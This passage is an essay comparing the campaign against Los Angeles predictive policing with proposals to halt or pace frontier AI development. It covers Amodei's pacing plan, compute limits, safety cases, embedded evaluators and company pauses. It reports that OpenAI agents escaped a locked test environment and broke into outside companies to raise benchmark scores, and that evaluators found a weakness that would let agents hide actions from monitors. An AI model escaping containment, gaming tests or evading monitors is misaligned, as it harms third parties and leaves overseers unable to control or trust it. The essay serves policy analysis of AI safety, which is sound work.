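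Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and then went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The other was an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers without being instructed to. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

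Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could have done little with the time. He compares aligning the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger. But he still opposes stopping, and in November he called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

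| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work toward superintelligence, worldwide | Knowing how to build it safely |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No halt proposed |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Nothing outright, but progress would slow | No halt proposed |

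The last two proposals are reforms, since companies would keep building frontier AI with more safeguards. The first two would stop some of that work, but they share a goal with alignment researchers, which is to learn how to build the technology safely. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee, writing for himself and not the company, argues that holding back more capable systems gives safety research the time it needs. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers stop certain work each time a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and tell their competitors so that the competitors could stop too.

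An alignment researcher can therefore support a moratorium without changing sides. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the coalition was trying to prevent the department from getting time to fix its tools.

### A comparison few people have made

Few writers seem to have compared the two disputes. Johnson and colleagues come close when they distinguish repairing an algorithm from abandoning it, and they note that repair cannot satisfy critics who object to a system's existence. But the systems they studied had specific purposes, such as screening job applicants or allocating home care. A campaign against frontier AI targets a whole line of research with thousands of uses, most of which nobody has objected to.

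*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) also considers refusing AI systems instead of reforming them. It focuses on "Impossible AI", systems for tasks that no AI could ever perform, and uses predictive policing as one example. But hardly anyone who wants to stop frontier AI argues that it cannot work.

### When an AI system does what it is told

The abolitionist case against predictive policing began with the claim that most of the harm comes from using the tools correctly. Abolitionists say the same of the institutions behind the tools. *Reforming Abolition*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes those institutions, in abolitionists' terms, as "designed to oppress and exclude".

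Some fears about AI fit this claim well. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. Suppose a government has an AI system that reads everyone's messages and lists the people most likely to organize a protest. If the system is aligned with the government's wishes, it produces an accurate list without refusing. Better alignment would make it more useful to the police and more dangerous to the protesters, as better aim would have done for the fire hoses in Rahman's comparison.

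Loss of control is a different problem, because the system does something its developers did not want. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents left a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They were trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Nobody at OpenAI benefited, and agents that kept to their limits would not have done it. The closest policing case is Porcha Woodruff's arrest after a false face match, which was also the abolitionists' weakest example of harm from correct use.

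Misuse falls between these cases. Alignment includes training a model to refuse some requests, so it may refuse to help a stranger make a biological weapon. PredPol could not refuse to send officers to a street. But alignment can protect the public from some of a developer's customers and still leave it exposed to the developer, which chooses what the model refuses. A government with enough power over the developer could change those choices.

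The two conditions in the October statement roughly match these dangers. Scientific consensus that a system is controllable would address the fear of losing control of it. Public support is the only condition that concerns who would hold the power, and it may not be enough. As in Khan and White's point about segregation, a majority could approve of a system that harmed a minority.

### Whether alignment helps the industry grow

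Abolitionists also claimed that repairing a harmful practice strengthens it and gives it legitimacy and money. Nielsen similarly argues that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic AI capabilities. For instance, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of alignment research and made chatbots much easier to sell.

Mowshowitz thinks companies invest far too little in alignment and would sell more AI if they invested more, which he calls a "win-win". Someone who thinks the industry should shrink would see higher sales as a drawback. Soares objects to the legitimacy that safety language can provide. He praised parts of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter but attacked its phrase "To realize AI's potential" for treating AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. The coalition had made the same complaint about describing police systems in terms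 of accountability.

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" gives this suspicion some support. Richard Ren and colleagues compared AI models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities, and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore make a more powerful model and report the higher scores as progress on safety. This is a good reason to distrust some tests, but it does not show that alignment research is useless, because a method can make a model both safer and more capable.

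The main argument on the other side is that alignment reduces the danger no matter who builds the system. Amodei says that when one company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it. He also tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and draws its competitors into both races.

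This disagreement depends partly on how likely somebody would be to build a dangerous system without alignment research. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody will build one within ten years, and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 18%. If alignment research halves the 20% chance but makes AI so attractive that somebody is certain to build the system, the risk falls to 10%. But if the public would otherwise have turned against AI, leaving only a 30% chance that anyone built the system, the risk would have been 6%, and the same research would have raised it to 10%.

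So the risk that reform will give a technology legitimacy matters most where refusing the technology is realistic. The LAPD could stop using PredPol by sending a memo. If several companies and countries will build frontier AI anyway, making it safer reduces the danger a lot, even if the added legitimacy increases it a little.

Safety work can also burden the company that does it. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July incident and expected this to increase the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tighter security also delayed its research. Police reforms, by contrast, have more often come with new equipment, such as body cameras.

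But investors do not seem to regard caution as a threat. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait briefly before using each new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. They had fallen below their offering price a week earlier, so the rise may have been unrelated to the announcement.

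### Giving up something that works

The abolitionists' last claim was that communities can pursue safety by other means. This was easy to defend for PredPol, because the department's own analysts could replace its maps. But stopping frontier AI could mean giving up a great deal. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His forecast may be far too optimistic, and his company sells AI, but if the forecast is even partly right, a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

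The signatories of the October statement can answer that less powerful systems would provide many of the same benefits. That might be true of a system that designs drugs. But nobody knows how many cures would require superintelligence, so nobody can say what benefits a ban on it alone would prevent.

Doubts about whether predictive policing works were among the most useful arguments against it. Sharma recommends that campaigners focus on whether such systems can work at all, and warns against "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a vendor's claims and so helps to advertise the product. PredPol's algorithm did find more crime than a human analyst, so calling crime forecasting impossible goes too far. But the algorithm's record was still poor enough that the department struggled to defend it.

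The argument does not transfer to frontier AI, because the evidence of danger is also evidence that the systems are capable. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in software while testing the company's defences. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The flaw could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. LASER looked incompetent because its list included people with no points. An AI that breaks into companies looks frightening, but that ability may also make it more attractive to a government that wants to break into computers.

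### One police department and many AI companies

The coalition had to persuade only one buyer, and no rival city gained an advantage over Los Angeles when it dropped PredPol. Frontier AI has several developers in at least two competing countries, and each has reason to fear stopping alone. If one company stops, its customers can move to another, as the LAPD turned from Flock to Axon.

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly although both would gain from cooperating. In this invented version, the numbers show how well one company does when it and a single rival each decide whether to slow down or race:

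| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced.

The table leaves out the technology's danger to the winner. Suppose that if either company races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with −20. If its rival slows down, a company that races expects 4(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 4 − 24*p*. Once *p* is above about 4%, that is less than the 3 it would get by slowing down too. But if the rival races, the catastrophe may happen anyway, and the company still expects slightly more from racing than from slowing down. It should therefore slow down only if it can trust its rival to do the same.

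This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think a worldwide halt is in every country's interest. If they are right that nobody can control a superintelligence, no country gains by building one first. It also explains why belief in the danger is not enough. Each company also needs to know what the others are doing, which is why Amodei calls evaluators inside companies the key step for "verifiability".

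Governments could change companies' incentives by making them slow down together, but they have shown little interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the idea an attempt to hold China back. According to *AI Tech Brief*, many senior Democrats in Congress privately preferred to wait until the next session before proposing rules for frontier AI. An agreement among companies alone might break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support.

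The obstacles are partly political rather than practical. The AI Futures Project, which develops plans for slowing AI, says the US government could make American companies pace their work today "with essentially no further preparation". Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a chosen level of capability. If the United States acted alone, it would have to accept that Chinese companies might catch up, though Amodei thinks controls on chip exports could slow them.

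### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Los Angeles could treat ending PredPol as an experiment. If car thefts had risen sharply afterwards, the department could have signed a new agreement, and researchers could have compared the city with others that kept the software. Police harm to a person may be permanent, as it was for the people officers killed in or around LASER Zones, but the city can still choose a better policy afterwards.

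A catastrophe with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to choose again. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like those in the July incident could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Society could recover from that, but not from the human extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. If the harm cannot be undone, a halt can make sense even without proof of the danger.

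A temporary victory is also worth less when the harm is irreversible. When Los Angeles went without LASER for a year, people on the program's list got a year without bulletins. A one-year halt on superintelligence does lasting good only if it leads to better alignment methods, stronger institutions or a longer halt. Otherwise, a company could build the same dangerous system once the halt ends.

Delay also causes irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment. This argument is weaker than one about extinction, but it applies to many people and becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts.

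### Who asks for a halt

The people who fought LASER could point to neighbors whom officers had stopped, photographed or visited at home. Their campaign drew its support from Skid Row and other places where the harm was concentrated. Extinction from AI would harm everyone, but it has no victims who can testify, so the concern is widespread but easy to set aside. In polling quoted in the comments under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of people did not want anyone to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast development without regulation. Few of the 64% would have campaigned as persistently as LASER's opponents, who spent three years going to police commission meetings.

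Some of the best-informed critics of frontier AI also work for the companies they want to restrain. Counts published with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the first evening. Nothing comparable happened at the LAPD. Insiders know how the technology works, and executives take them seriously. But insiders' salaries and shares depend on the technology's success, so they may prefer a remedy that lets the work go on.

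A few people have refused to build frontier AI. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton also left Anthropic's safety team, to evaluate AI independently. A resignation commits only the person who resigns, and Anthropic can hire replacements.

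Data centers are a more local target. A member of Congress from New Jersey called in June for a freeze on building them, according to *AI Tech Brief*. Residents near a planned site pay electricity bills and can complain to a county board, so their position is closer to the Los Angeles campaigners'. But stopping one site may only move it to another county, and a neighbor who worries about power prices may not object to superintelligence being built elsewhere.

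### Limits on computing power

Of the measures now under discussion, a binding limit on the computing power companies may use to train a model comes closest to a non-reformist reform, because it reduces the companies' power by directly restricting what they can build.

Developers often estimate the number of operations in a training run as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it learns from). A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A limit of 10²⁵ would prohibit it but allow one with a tenth of the parameters and slightly less text.

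A fixed computing limit becomes weaker as methods improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for the same result each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁵ operations could do what takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ today, and developers could legally train a model as capable as one the limit had prohibited. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to restrict research into more efficient methods.

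Moving that power to the people affected is harder. Somebody has to count the chips and inspect the data centers, probably a national government or an international body, so power would move from companies to officials, and only indirectly to the public. An organizer who distrusts police surveillance might reasonably dislike a system for monitoring the world's computers, even if it were used on companies instead of residents.

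### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. If the law required one before training, companies would have to justify a dangerous project before starting it, and an unconvinced regulator could refuse permission. San Diego's surveillance ordinance gives the city council a similar power over police tools.

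If no one had the power to refuse it, a safety case would resemble the bias audits that abolitionists reject. The company would write it, pass, and show the result to its critics. Mowshowitz has this worry about risk assessments and testing, the first two of the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. He asks who would audit the reports and how a law could stop companies from gaming them. He accuses Anthropic of already keeping one safety document to satisfy a California law and another that it actually follows.

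Embedded evaluators have a similar limitation. They work inside a company, with access like that of its employees, and can check whether its practices match its promises. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". But under his plan, they verify and report and cannot stop a training run. By Mowshowitz's account, companies have also not given them the promised full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

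The evaluators have already found things the public would not otherwise know. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. METR also reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

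Both arrangements are reformist by Critical Resistance's standards, because the companies keep their models and gain credibility. The audit of LASER was reformist too, but the coalition found a use for it. Nobody has yet built a campaign that could turn METR's findings into a decision to stop. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the Los Angeles police commission, a civilian body that can question the people in charge and overrule them.

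### The 2026 pauses

Companies can also stop voluntarily, and in 2026 they did so several times. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused a type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its defences. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. In September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, it again paused training of its most capable models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, and disclosed this on October 23.

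These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, and the company used them to fix real faults. They also refute the claim that a company facing competition will never stop. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when it had done enough, and the public learned three weeks later that training had resumed. In Los Angeles, residents at least had a chance to comment before the police commissioners lifted their moratorium.

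Anthropic took a milder step without an incident forcing it to. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

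Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow down when he should stop the car. He supposes that AI, once it can improve itself, might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and six of the longer waits Amodei recommended would add up to between 360 and 540 days. Even those totals probably overstate the delay, since Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

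### Pledges that companies can rewrite

Anthropic had once promised more than a two-week wait. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Amodei later said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that "our commitments have held up pretty well". In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had broken a promise to define its fourth safety level in full before releasing a model at the third. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

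In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The prisoner's dilemma would predict this. A company that keeps a promise to stop alone loses the most when a rival is close behind, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

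Nine months after the change, Anthropic delayed a model although no law required it to, so the change does not prove that its promises are worthless. But a pledge that a company can rewrite leaves all the power with the company, so it fails the abolitionist test even when the company keeps it. Amodei seems to accept part of this criticism, since he wants legislation and says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

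Amodei also made a new promise in November, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz complains that he does not explain how the company would find out. Under the promise as written, Anthropic would make that judgment itself.
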